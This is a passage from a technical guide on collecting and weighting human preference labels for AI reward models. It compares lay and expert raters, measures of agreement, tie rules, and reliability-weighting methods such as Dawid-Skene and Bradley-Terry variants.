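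Legree, Psotka and colleagues (2005), in *Using Consensus Based Measurement to Assess Emotional Intelligence*, asked whether the average rating of the people taking the test could replace expert ratings as the scoring key. They compared the two kinds of key on four tests. The last column below converts each correlation r into the share of randomly chosen pairs of responses that both keys would put in the same order. This share is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π if the ratings follow bell curves.

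| Test | Experts | Test-takers | Correlation between keys | Same order on a random pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising soldiers, early test | A small number | 193 | 0.72 | 76% |
| Supervising soldiers, later test | 88 | 1,891 | 0.89 | 85% |
| Emotional intelligence | 21 | 2,112 | 0.91 | 86% |
| Military leadership | 50 | 355 | 0.96 | 91% |

The keys agree well because, as Legree and colleagues point out, averaging cancels the novices' errors as long as the novices share no systematic bias. Lay ratings of heating advice may not meet that condition, because many raters may hold the valve theory of thermostats.

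The test-takers also had some relevant knowledge. The leadership test compared lieutenant colonels with West Point cadets, who had little army experience but knew something about authority and getting on with people. When Legree and colleagues built a key from only the lowest-scoring quarter of cadets, its correlation with the experts' key fell to 0.85. In that key, the ratings of good and bad responses were also much closer together.

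A high correlation across a whole test can hide disagreement about close choices, because even novices can usually tell a terrible response from an excellent one. *Can You Crowdsource Expertise?* (Brown, Grossenbacher and colleagues, 2021) compared experts with Mechanical Turk workers on three tests for different jobs. The workers were most accurate about the best and worst responses, and matched the experts least well on the most job-specific test. Samples of 30 to 40 workers gave adequate estimates of the experts' ratings for most items.

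Real expertise can still improve a key. *The Role of Expertise in Scoring Situational Judgment Tests* found that keys from highly experienced experts made test scores better predictors than keys from crowdsourced novices or ordinary job-holders did. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between two keys, because it does not assume that either key is correct. It also suggests that "expert" panels of ordinary job-holders may lose some of the benefit. Quinn (2009) had already criticised test designers for choosing experts by convenience, in *Source of Expertise in Scoring Key Development*.

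These results support using a large lay pool to label preferences on everyday questions about dealing with people. They give much less support for using one on questions that need technical or local knowledge, especially when both answers look reasonable.

### The ceiling that expert error sets

If the reference labels contain errors, even a perfect rater will appear to make mistakes. The rate at which two experts agree gives an estimate of how many. Suppose both experts are right with probability q on every two-way choice, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is a = q² + (1 − q)². Solving for q gives:

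q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The formula assumes that both experts do better than chance, because the equation has another solution in which they are usually wrong. If they agree on 75% of choices, each is right about 85% of the time. A perfect rater would match only 85% of one expert's labels. A rater who is right 75% of the time would match about 68%, including the choices that both get wrong (0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15).

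| Two experts agree on | Each expert is right, and a perfect rater matches one of them | A rater who is right 75% of the time matches one of them |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 61% |
| 65% | 77% | 64% |
| 75% | 85% | 68% |
| 90% | 95% | 72% |

A developer can reverse the calculation to estimate a lay rater's accuracy. If the rater agrees with an expert of accuracy q on a share m of choices, and their errors are independent, the rater's accuracy is (m + q − 1) / (2q − 1). With m at 68% and q at 85%, this gives roughly 75%.

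The formula usually overestimates experts' accuracy, because some choices are harder than others. Suppose two experts are always right on half the choices and guess on the other half. They agree on 75% of all choices, which gives an estimated accuracy of 85% for each expert, but their true accuracy is 75%. Shared misconceptions also inflate the estimate, because the experts then agree on their errors. If the experts want different things from an answer, q has no clear meaning.

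### Choosing how to combine a panel

A single expert is the cheapest reference and applies one consistent view. This works well when the developer has tested that expert's labels against measured outcomes. Otherwise, a second expert should independently label a sample of the same items, because the developer cannot tell from one person's labels how often another expert would disagree.

A majority vote reduces independent errors. If three experts are each right 85% of the time, their majority is right about 94% of the time. But voting helps little when experts have different aims, and the results can contradict one another. Suppose three psychiatrists rank three answers in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Two of them prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on these majority votes would give all three answers the same score, although no psychiatrist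 thought they were equally good.

Discussion helps when experts disagree because one of them missed something or because they made different assumptions about a detail, such as the user's heating system. The experts should record their own labels before they talk, so that the developer can see who changed their mind and why.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that discussion would have settled the psychiatrists' disagreement about boundaries, because one of them would have had to give up a considered view of what AI systems should do. They also warn that long discussions can make experts conform to the group.

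*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a way to write down a shared standard. Senior experts judge the same AI answers and explain their reasoning in interviews. A smaller group turns the explanations into written criteria, then revises the criteria until experts from different backgrounds can apply them consistently. This should help where experts reason similarly but explain themselves differently. But people can apply a wrong rule consistently, so the criteria still need to be checked against outcomes where possible.

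When experts differ because of their values, the developer should keep every expert's label. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they begin, so each label comes with the approach behind it. They also suggest measuring agreement on each quality separately, because a panel may agree well enough to average its scores for active listening but not for boundaries.

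The developer can then choose the approach that fits the product. A crisis line, for example, could give more weight to psychiatrists whose approach suits people in immediate danger, and send answers they disagree about to a human reviewer. A general-purpose chatbot may be talking to someone in crisis or someone casually looking for ways to cope with stress. Jafari and colleagues regard switching between approaches during a conversation as an unsolved problem.

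## Running a side-by-side labelling study

Published research can suggest where lay raters and experts are likely to disagree, but not how much they will disagree in a new dataset. A developer can measure this with a side-by-side labelling study, in which lay raters and experts independently label the same items.

### Setting up the study

Developers should divide the prompts by subject before sampling, because close agreement on most subjects can hide a large gap on one. A dataset of household advice might need separate samples for heating, walking routes and recipes. Within each subject, developers should pick items at random, since picking the ones that look controversial would exaggerate the gap. If the dataset needs both specialists and locally experienced raters, developers should put the two groups in separate pools.

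At least two raters from each pool should label every item. With only one from each, a difference between the pools could just be a difference between two people. Raters should not see one another's labels or know which model wrote which answer. Both pools need the same instructions, web access and time. If specialists get 20 minutes per item and lay raters get 3, the study partly measures the effect of time.

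The lay and expert pools must also answer the same question in the same format. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people on a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of AI answers in two ways: by scoring each answer from 1 to 5, and by choosing the better answer or neither. A person's scores implied the same preference as their direct choice only 60% of the time, and the opposite preference 12% of the time. A developer who asked lay raters to choose and experts to score would therefore find differences even if the two groups had the same preferences.

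The developer should randomise the order of the two answers and record it. Jha reports that the labels in MultiPref, which has two crowdworkers and two screened experts label each comparison, lean towards answer B by 1.78 to 1. Not every study finds such a lean, and *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found no bias towards the first or second answer. If the developer has randomised the order, a lean as large as MultiPref's must come from the position, because better answers are equally likely to appear in either place.

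Each rater should also see some items twice, ideally days apart and with the order of the answers swapped. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate how similar two answers were, and included both repeats of this kind and pairs of identical answers. In a preference study, an attentive rater should call identical answers a tie.

Finally, the developer should store every label with a code for the rater who gave it. Jha wanted to compare pools in two more datasets but could not. PRISM had only one participant per conversation, so no two people had judged the same item, and the version of HelpSteer2 that Jha used contained combined scores without rater identities.

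Rater codes also help the developer calculate realistic margins of error. If five specialists each label every item, one person's habit affects a fifth of the expert labels, so treating every label as independent will make the results look too precise. The developer can instead repeatedly resample both raters and items at random from the study and measure how much the results vary.

### Measuring agreement and reversals

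Agreement within a pool is the share of items on which two raters from the same pool give the same label. Agreement between pools is the share on which a rater from one pool gives the same label as a rater from the other. The developer should also count winner reversals, which are items where the pools pick opposite winners.

Raw agreement can be high just because most labels are the same, as when the law professors usually preferred Gemini's answers. Kappa corrects for this:

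kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, extend kappa to pairs of raters from different pools and call the result cross-kappa. A low cross-kappa can mean that the pools differ, or only that raters in each pool rarely agree with one another. To separate these explanations, they divide it by the agreement within the pools:

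normalised cross-kappa = cross-kappa / √(lay kappa × expert kappa)

Suppose kappa is 0.25 within the lay pool and 0.36 within the expert pool, so the square root of their product is 0.30. If cross-kappa is 0.27, dividing it by 0.30 gives a normalised value of 0.9, and the pools judge the items nearly the same way on average. If cross-kappa is 0.15, the normalised value is 0.5, which suggests a real difference between the pools. The normalised value doesn't show what the difference is or which pool is right.

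These figures describe individual raters. A developer who plans to train on majority votes or averages should compare those instead, since *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) points out that combined labels are more reliable than single ones.

### How many items to label

For a reversal rate p, the number of items needed for a given margin of error, at 95% confidence, is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin²

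A developer who expects a reversal rate of 9% and wants to estimate it to within 2 percentage points needs about 790 items. With 200 items the margin is about 4 points, and with 100 it is nearly 6. If a subject requires its own estimate to within 2 points, the developer needs about 790 items in that subject.

Only items that enter the calculation count towards the 790. If the developer uses two raters per pool and keeps only the items on which both pairs agree, most of the sample may drop out. In MultiPref, 27.6% of comparisons met that condition. At that rate, the developer would need about 2,860 items and 11,400 labels to keep 790 items.

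Three raters per pool can be cheaper. Unless they often choose ties, they will reach a majority on nearly every item, so about 800 items and 4,800 labels would be enough. However, a two-to-one vote is weaker evidence of a pool's view than a unanimous pair, so more reversals would occur by chance.

### What MultiPref can and cannot show

MultiPref, which Miranda and colleagues released in 2024, uses much of this design. It contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six AI models, and four raters per comparison each recorded a preference on a five-point scale.

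MultiPref's "experts" may not be specialists in the subjects they judged. According to Zhang and colleagues, the dataset's creators judged raters' expertise by their education, such as whether they had a bachelor's or graduate degree. All 189 raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. A history graduate judging an answer about boilers may know no more about them than the non-expert raters do, so the gap between the two groups in MultiPref could be smaller than the gap between lay raters and heating engineers.

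Jha's reanalysis, a single-author preprint, found that the two experts on an item gave different labels (A, B or tie) 50.1% of the time. The main analysis therefore used only the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The expert and crowdworker labels differed on 23.6% of these comparisons, with opposite winners on 9.2% and a winner from one pool but a tie from the other on 14.4%.

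Jha calls the 9.2% a floor because raters tend to agree on easier items. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) found a similar pattern in labels for anti-immigrant content on TikTok. An expert who had not seen the crowd's labels matched the majority on 96.3% of items where the crowd was unanimous, but only 71.8% where it was split.

But expertise may not have caused these reversals, since chance alone could produce a similar rate. Jha's other comparison supports this. It used MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, where the benchmark's authors and recruited experts had judged some of the same answers. The two groups named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparisons, although neither was a lay pool. The questions and models were different, so the two rates are only roughly comparable.

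To measure the effect of chance, a developer can have four lay raters label each item in a sample, then split the raters at random into two pairs. If the two lay pairs give opposite labels on 8% of items, and lay and expert pairs do so on 9%, the type of rater explains little of the lay-expert disagreement. If the two lay pairs give opposite labels on only 3%, the type of rater probably explains most of it. Having four experts label each item would provide the same check on the expert pool.

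### How tie rules change the result

If two raters in a pool disagree, the developer needs a rule for turning their labels into one. Jha tried several rules on MultiPref.

| If two raters in a pool disagree | Pools give different labels | Pools name opposite winners | Models that change rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer A to B, and either to a tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer A to a tie, and a tie to B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |
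| Prefer B to a tie, and a tie to A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| Record a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| Leave the comparison out | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |

The rule in the first row causes many of the reversals it is used to count. For example, if one expert chooses A while the other expert and both crowdworkers choose B, the rule records A for the experts and B for the crowdworkers. The comparison then counts as a reversal, even though three of the four raters chose B.

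The last two rows describe the same reversals. Under either rule, a reversal requires both experts to choose one answer and both crowdworkers to choose the other. That happened on about 265 comparisons, which is 9.2% of the 2,885 where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed with each other, but 2.5% of all 10,461. A reversal rate therefore means little unless the developer reports the tie rule and the number of comparisons used to calculate it.

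Ties affect simple agreement figures too. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, two people gave the same preference label on 59% of pairs. If a "no preference" label counts as agreeing with any other label, the figure rises to 81%.

Developers should decide how to count ties before they see any labels. They can also let raters record a tie and then ask them which answer they would pick if they had to. Keeping both responses lets developers test whether a result depends on how ties are counted.

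### Why a stable ranking can hide the gap

Jha also ranked the six models by how often they won, once with each pool's labels, and got the same order both times. An AI company that only wants to know which of a few models people prefer might conclude that lay labels are good enough.

The ranking stayed the same partly by luck. One pair of neighbouring models was 11.1 percentage points apart, but the other four gaps were all under 3 points. Changing the pool shifted the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points. The two closest models were 0.8 points apart, and Jha calculated a 38% chance that they would swap places. When Jha randomly resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed rank 28% of the time.

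Longer rankings are more likely to change order. Ten models spread evenly over the same range of win rates would be 2.2 points apart. The change in the gap between two neighbours has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so each neighbouring pair has about a 20% chance of swapping. With nine such pairs, the chance of at least one swap is about 86%. With twenty models, a swap is almost certain. These estimates assume that the shifts are independent and follow a bell curve. Jha could check these assumptions against only six models.

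A reward model learns from individual labels, so we can infer little about its training data from a stable ranking. Problems in that data may not show up in the model's accuracy either. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) randomly swapped the winner and loser in 10% of training comparisons, and accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

AI judges can't settle which pool of labellers is right. Jha had three freely downloadable models judge a sample of 2,500 MultiPref comparisons in both answer orders. When a judge gave the same verdict in both orders, it matched the crowdworkers' majority 47% to 54% of the time and the experts' majority 43% to 47% of the time. All three judges agreed more often with the crowdworkers, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points.

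The reason is unclear. One possible explanation is that the experts' labels were noisier, which would make any judge match them less often. If so, Jha expected the gap to be largest for the most consistent judge. That judge had the smallest gap, so Jha withdrew the explanation, although three judges are too few to rule it out. Another possibility, which Jha did not test, is that developers had trained these models on crowdworkers' preferences. Whatever the reason, anyone who claims that an AI judge "agrees with humans" should specify which group of labellers they mean.

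### Testing for systematic bias

If lay raters share a bias, their disagreements with experts should lean in one direction. To test for this, the developer picks a feature that might influence lay raters, such as length, and counts how often each pool chose the longer answer when the two disagreed.

Suppose experts and lay raters label 500 pairs of answers about heating, with no ties. The experts prefer the shorter answer in 300 pairs. The two groups disagree on 120 pairs, and in 84 of these the lay raters prefer the longer answer.

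| | Lay pool chose the shorter answer | Lay pool chose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Experts chose the shorter answer | 216 | 84 |
| Experts chose the longer answer | 36 | 164 |

If disagreements were equally likely to go either way, the lay pool would have chosen the longer answer in about 60 of the 120, with a standard deviation of √(120 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 5.5. The actual count was 24 higher than expected, or 4.4 standard deviations. Chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than 1 in 10,000 studies.

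However, an even split is the wrong benchmark if the lay pool is noisier than the expert pool. Suppose the experts are always right and lay raters make random errors at the same rate on every pair. The shorter answer is better in 60% of the pairs, so 60% of the errors will favour the longer one. We would then expect 72 out of 120 from noise alone, not 60. The standard deviation is √(120 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 5.4, so z is only 2.2. A gap this large would occur by chance in about one in 40 studies.

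If the experts also make random errors, the expected number is between 60 and 72, and it is 60 if both pools are equally noisy. A developer who suspects that lay raters are the noisier pool should therefore test against 72. The lay pool chose the longer answer in 28% of the pairs where experts chose the shorter one (84 of 300), and the shorter answer in 18% of the pairs where experts chose the longer one (36 of 200). This is fairly good evidence that the lay pool favours longer answers, but it is much weaker than the evidence from the first calculation.

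The difference could instead arise because the two answers were closer in quality when the shorter one was better, leading lay raters to make more random errors on those pairs. The developer can check this by repeating the test on pairs where the experts recorded a strong preference. The developer still cannot tell from this test which pool is biased, because experts who dislike long answers would produce the same table. Identifying the biased pool would require a measured outcome or another independent reference.

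Developers should choose the features to test before looking at the results. If they test ten unrelated features that make no difference, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass the usual one-in-twenty significance threshold. Jha wrote down a rule before each analysis. One rule was to stop and report an unchanged ranking instead of adding models until the order changed.

### Reading the disagreements

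Labellers who favour longer answers may be responding to something that often comes with length, such as a fuller explanation. Finding out requires reading the items on which the lay and expert pools disagree.

In MultiPref, raters' preferences conflicted on about 39% of comparisons, not counting those where everyone recorded a tie or only a slight preference. Zhang and colleagues read 100 contested comparisons from MultiPref and 100 from HelpSteer2 and drew up a useful list of ten causes of disagreement. Three of them then sorted 50 new comparisons from each dataset by cause, and could assign more than one cause to each comparison. The table groups the ten causes and suggests what a developer could do if lay raters and experts disagree for each reason.

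| Cause | Share of MultiPref sample | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| The question has more than one reasonable meaning | 20% | Clarify the question and collect the labels again |
| Length | 38% | Ask users how much detail they want |
| Layout | 20% | Use the choices of intended readers |
| Technical level | 10% | State in the prompt who will read the answer |
| Artistic taste | 14% | Keep the pools' labels separate |
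| Whether or how to refuse a request | 4% to 20% for each of four causes | Decide on a policy and explain it to both pools |
| Factual errors or garbled output | 14% | Check the facts and use the specialist's label |

For a comparison of lay and expert labels, this list needs more causes of disagreement. One is an omission that only a specialist would notice, such as a missing warning about a drug interaction. Another is a local fact that neither answer mentions, such as an underpass that floods. A third is a mistake by the expert.

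Two people should sort the disagreements independently, and at least one should know the subject. Otherwise they may attribute a choice to length because they missed the factual error that decided it. Neither should know which pool chose which answer, because someone who knows the experts chose B will tend to look for reasons B is better. Even careful sorters will disagree. Zhang and colleagues, for example, had a kappa of 0.59 for exact matches on the MultiPref sample. Reading 100 disagreements is enough to estimate the share due to each cause to within about 10 percentage points.

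Software cannot yet replace this reading. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict both the average and the spread of raters' opinions. From a pair of MultiPref comparisons, only one of them strongly contested, their best model picked out the contested one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### What repeated questions reveal

Some disagreements between pools arise because raters would not give the same label twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared AI answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called the answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", although with so few pairs that difference could be due to chance.

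Raters' agreement with themselves on repeated items helps readers interpret their agreement with each other. If a rater makes their usual choice on each pair 80% of the time, two of their labels for the same pair will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), as will labels from two such raters with the same usual choices. If lay raters match themselves on 68% of repeated items and match experts on 65%, lack of expertise probably explains little of their disagreement with experts.

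*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) suggests four checks on a rater's consistency. The developer can repeat an item later, reword it, swap the order of the answers, or ask about related items that should receive similar judgements.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked in PRISM for people who had scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once. In 44 cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no real preference but gave a score because the task required one. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps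 seeing it first as balanced and later as evasive.

The researchers assigned these categories by reading the cases, and they looked only at scores that had changed, so the results do not show how common non-attitudes are among all labels. The distinction is still useful. If raters have no preference between two greetings, a tie option will help more than an expert will. If they waver because a reply is both balanced and evasive, the developer can ask about each quality separately.

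Removing inconsistent raters can also change the majority label. Ghafouri and colleagues analysed PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful requests were. Less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing them reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The consistent raters may have been more careful or simply stricter. The researchers did not test whether this filtering improves a reward model. A developer should therefore compare results with and without the inconsistent raters before deciding to remove them.

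Raters can label consistently without knowing the subject well. In the Geo-Wiki project, non-specialists repeated their labels about as often as specialists did but were less accurate. Consistent raters may also understand the same question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that some may interpret "helpful" as informative and others as emotionally supportive. Each rater can apply their own interpretation consistently, so the developer cannot detect the difference from repeated items and has to ask raters what they took the word to mean.

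Raters' explanations of their choices are less reliable than they seem. Wu had 50 people choose between AI answers and explain each choice on a separate page. In 200 cases, that page secretly presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to report the switch 91% of the time, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. The page did not show the two answers side by side, which made the switch harder to spot, and some people may have noticed but said nothing. Explanations can still point to facts that a developer can check, but a convincing explanation does not show that the rater would make the same choice again.

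## Estimating reliability and weighting the labels

A side-by-side study measures how often lay raters and experts disagree, but the developer still has to train on their conflicting labels. A large lay pool outvotes a few experts if every label counts equally, but the reward model can't learn what lay raters know if the developer discards their labels. As a compromise, reliability weights give more influence to raters who are right more often.

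### Weights for known accuracies

Suppose the developer knows how often each rater is right, either answer is equally likely to be the better one, and raters err independently. A vote from a rater who is right with probability p then multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen answer by p / (1 − p). Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so the best rule is to give each vote the weight

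weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

and pick the answer with the larger total.

| Rater is right | Weight | Agreeing lay raters (each right 65% of the time) needed to outvote this rater |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.60 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 4 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 2 |
| 65% | 0.62 | 2 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 40% | −0.41 | None |

Four lay raters who agree have a total weight of 2.48, which is enough to outvote an expert who is right 90% of the time, but three have a total of 1.86, which is not. When four lay raters outvote the expert, their answer has only a 57% chance of being right.

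In the earlier example of three pharmacists and eight lay raters, the weights raise the accuracy of the vote from about 60% to about 97%, which the pharmacists would also achieve by voting alone.

The rule fails when raters share errors. If the four lay raters repeat the same web page, for example, their total weight should be 0.62 instead of 2.48, and the expert has an 83% chance of being right.

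More often, raters share only some of their errors. A rough correction from survey statistics divides the number of raters, n, by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two raters' errors. If ρ is 0.3, four lay raters count as about 2.1 independent ones. Their total weight falls to 1.3, so the expert's label outweighs theirs.

### Estimating accuracy from the labels

Developers rarely know each rater's accuracy in advance. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate it from the labels alone, and many later methods build on it. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply it to preference labels in four steps:

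1. Guess the true label of each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and estimate a confusion matrix for each rater. This table records how often the rater chooses A, B or a tie when the true label is A, when it is B and when it is a tie.
3. Use the confusion matrices to recalculate the probability of each true label on each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

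In step 3, the probability that a label is true is proportional to how common that label is overall, multiplied by each rater's probability of responding as they did if that label were true. Suppose A and B are equally common and there are no ties. Two raters who are each right 60% of the time choose A, and one who is right 90% of the time chooses B. The product for A is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.018, and for B it is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.072. B therefore has an 80% chance of being the true label, although most raters chose A. When the method returns to step 2, this item counts as 80% of a B item and 20% of an A item.

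A confusion matrix holds more information than a single accuracy figure. It can show that a rater often records a tie when one answer is better, or favours the answer shown second.

The estimates are unreliable for raters who have labelled few items. When Huang and colleagues ran the method on MultiPref, the average reliability score was 0.65 out of 1, and most of the raters who scored below 0.4 had labelled very few items. A specialist who receives all the hardest questions may also score below a lay rater who receives easy ones, because the method's equations contain no term for difficulty. Huang and colleagues nevertheless argue that the method allows for it. Some later methods also estimate the difficulty of each item.

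### Reliability inside the reward model

The Dawid-Skene method produces one cleaned-up label per item, and the developer then trains a reward model on those labels. The developer can instead estimate reliability during training, using the kind of term that Daniels-Koch and Freedman added to the Bradley-Terry formula. Each rater k has a number αₖ that multiplies the reward difference:

P(rater k prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αₖ(r(A) − r(B))))

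If A's score is 1 higher than B's, a rater with an α of 2 chooses A 88% of the time, compared with 73% for an α of 1 and 62% for an α of 0.5. A rater with an α of 0 chooses at random, and one with an α of −1 chooses A 27% of the time. Doubling every α and halving every reward score would leave the predictions unchanged, so the developer has to fix the scale, for instance by giving the most reliable rater an α of 1.

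*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula and describes an older alternative, Crowd-BT, which assumes that rater k makes an ordinary Bradley-Terry choice but sometimes reports the opposite one. The two formulas give similar results when the scores are close, but not when they are far apart. With a score gap of 0.5, a rater with an α of 0.5 picks the better answer 56% of the time, and a rater who reports the opposite choice 20% of the time picks it 57% of the time. With a gap of 5, the figures are 92% and 80%. Multiplying the gap by α therefore suits raters who miss subtle differences, while Crowd-BT suits raters who sometimes click the wrong box even when the answer is obvious.

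Estimating reliability during training also works when each item has only one label. The reward model learns from other raters' answers to similar questions, so its predictions can be used to check whether a rater's choices fit the general pattern, although choices that fit may still be wrong.

### How two engineers get a negative weight

Suppose eight lay raters and two heating engineers answer 20 questions about thermostats. On 12 of them, every lay rater gives the wrong answer because they rely on the valve theory, which treats a thermostat like a tap. Both engineers answer those 12 correctly, and everyone answers the other eight correctly. The developer has no answer key and scores each rater against the majority.

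| | Actually right | Agrees with the majority | Weight estimated from the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each lay rater | 40% | 100% | Unlimited, so software must cap it |
| Each engineer | 100% | 40% | −0.41 |

The negative weight makes an engineer's vote for an answer count as evidence against it. Repeating the Dawid-Skene steps does not help, because the new weights give the same 12 wrong answers, which then give the same weights.

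No calculation can solve this problem from the labels alone. The ten people could have given these same labels if the lay raters had been right on the 12 questions and the engineers wrong. The Bradley-Terry version has the same weakness, because reversing the sign of every reward score and every α leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues therefore start by trusting all raters equally and setting all rewards to zero, so that the majority determines the signs.

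They tested this on simulated raters. Reliable raters tended to prefer the option with the higher true reward, and adversarial raters tended to prefer the other. With three reliable raters and one adversarial rater, the program learned the right direction in all 200 runs. With one reliable rater and three adversarial ones, it learned the reverse in all 200. They then tried every mix of reliable, random and adversarial raters in a group of ten. The program learned the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones, and failed when adversarial raters outnumbered reliable ones.

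The Dawid-Skene method can fail just as badly. In *REALM*, Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) simulated one rater who was right 90% of the time and two who were each right only 10% of the time. On a four-choice quiz, a language model trained on the Dawid-Skene labels answered 19.4% of test questions correctly, worse than guessing. The same model scored 44.9% when trained on all the raw labels, regardless of who gave them.

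### Anchoring the weights with known answers

Seed questions can correct the error in the thermostat example because they supply evidence that does not depend on the majority. Suppose the developer adds ten questions with measured answers, six of which depend on the valve theory. Each engineer gets all ten right, and each lay rater gets four right. To keep the weights finite, the developer adds one imaginary right answer and one wrong one to each rater's record. Each engineer's estimated accuracy is then 11/12, with a weight of 2.40, and each lay rater's is 5/12, with a weight of −0.34. With these weights, the vote gets all 20 original questions right.

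The seed questions work only if they test for the misconception. If all ten were routine questions that everyone answers correctly, every rater would have a weight of 2.40, and the eight lay raters would still outvote the engineers.

The developer should estimate the starting weights from the ten seed questions alone. Suppose the developer instead combined those known answers with majority-vote guesses for the other 20 questions and ran the Dawid-Skene method on all 30. The lay raters would match these working answers on 24 questions (80%) and the engineers on 18 (60%), so the lay raters' labels would still outweigh the engineers' in every disagreement.

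Negative weights are risky even when they come from seed questions. Suppose one of the engineers leaves, and the remaining engineer and all eight lay raters choose the correct answer to a routine question. The engineer contributes 2.40 in its favour, but the lay raters contribute 2.69 against it, so the formula rejects an answer that everybody chose. The formula makes this error because it treats one shared misconception as eight independent tendencies to be wrong. Setting negative weights to zero is safer unless a rater seems to reverse nearly every answer, perhaps because they misread which button means "better".

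A short test also gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. For a rater who is right 80% of the time, 20 seed questions leave a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

A company cannot easily use seed questions with known answers to test chatbot users who choose between two answers to their own question, because it does not control what they ask. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes taking the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. An attentive user should prefer the stronger model's answer more often than a user who clicks at random.

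The labels alone don't show how attentive a user is. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be paying full attention, if that model deserves to win 60% of the time, or paying attention only 20% of the time and choosing at random otherwise, if it deserves to win every time. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few tens of comparisons to establish how often the stronger model should win.

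Fifty expert labels may be too few for precise weights. If the true rate at which experts prefer the stronger model is 60%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. A user who picks the stronger model 55% of the time would have an estimated attentiveness of 0.5 if the true rate is 60%, but only 0.25 if it is 70%. The method would also misclassify users as inattentive if they have good reasons to prefer the weaker model's answers.

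Risk analysts have long used seed questions to weight experts. In Roger Cooke's method, described in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), each expert gives ranges for quantities that the analyst already knows or will soon learn, such as the failure rate of a valve. About nine in ten of an expert's 90% ranges should contain the true value. An expert's weight depends on how closely the ranges meet that standard and how narrow they are, and experts below a cut-off get no weight. A developer could adapt this by asking raters how confident they are in each choice. A rater who claims to be 90% sure but is right half the time should get less weight than one who admits to guessing.

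### Adding a term for length or another cue

A single reliability number cannot describe a rater who is biased towards one kind of answer. In the earlier invented study of 500 pairs of answers about heating, the lay pool matched the experts on 76% of pairs. If the experts were right, that accuracy gives every lay vote a weight of 1.15. But the lay pool's error rate was 28% where the shorter answer was better and 18% where the longer one was. A vote for the shorter answer is therefore stronger evidence, with a correct weight of ln(0.72/0.18) = 1.39, compared with ln(0.82/0.28) = 1.07 for a vote for the longer one.

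A developer can get these separate weights from the Dawid-Skene method by recording each choice as "longer" or "shorter" instead of A or B. The confusion matrix then shows how each rater responds to length.

In a reward model, the developer can add a term for the cue:

P(rater k prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[αₖ(r(A) − r(B)) + bₖ(c(A) − c(B))]))

Here c is the cue, such as length in hundreds of words, and bₖ is how strongly rater k favours it. Suppose a rater has an α of 1 and a b of 0.5, and answer A is 200 words longer than B. If the answers are equally good, the rater chooses A 73% of the time. If B is better by 0.4, the rater still chooses A 65% of the time. Without the cue term, the formula would predict an even split between equally good answers for any value of α. After training, the developer scores new answers with r alone.

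But if every rater likes long answers, the model can treat length as part of quality. With every α equal to 1, adding 0.5 per hundred words to every reward score and subtracting 0.5 from every rater's length coefficient b changes none of the predicted choices. The labels show only how raters differ in their response to length, so the developer needs outside evidence to set the zero point for b. The developer could, for example, set b to zero for specialists whose choices match measured outcomes equally well whether the longer or the shorter answer is right.

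Another option is to show raters the same answer with and without 100 words of padding. If 60% choose the padded version, the extra length adds ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, to the log-odds of an answer being chosen. This test would miss raters who dislike obvious padding but assume that a long technical answer must be thorough.

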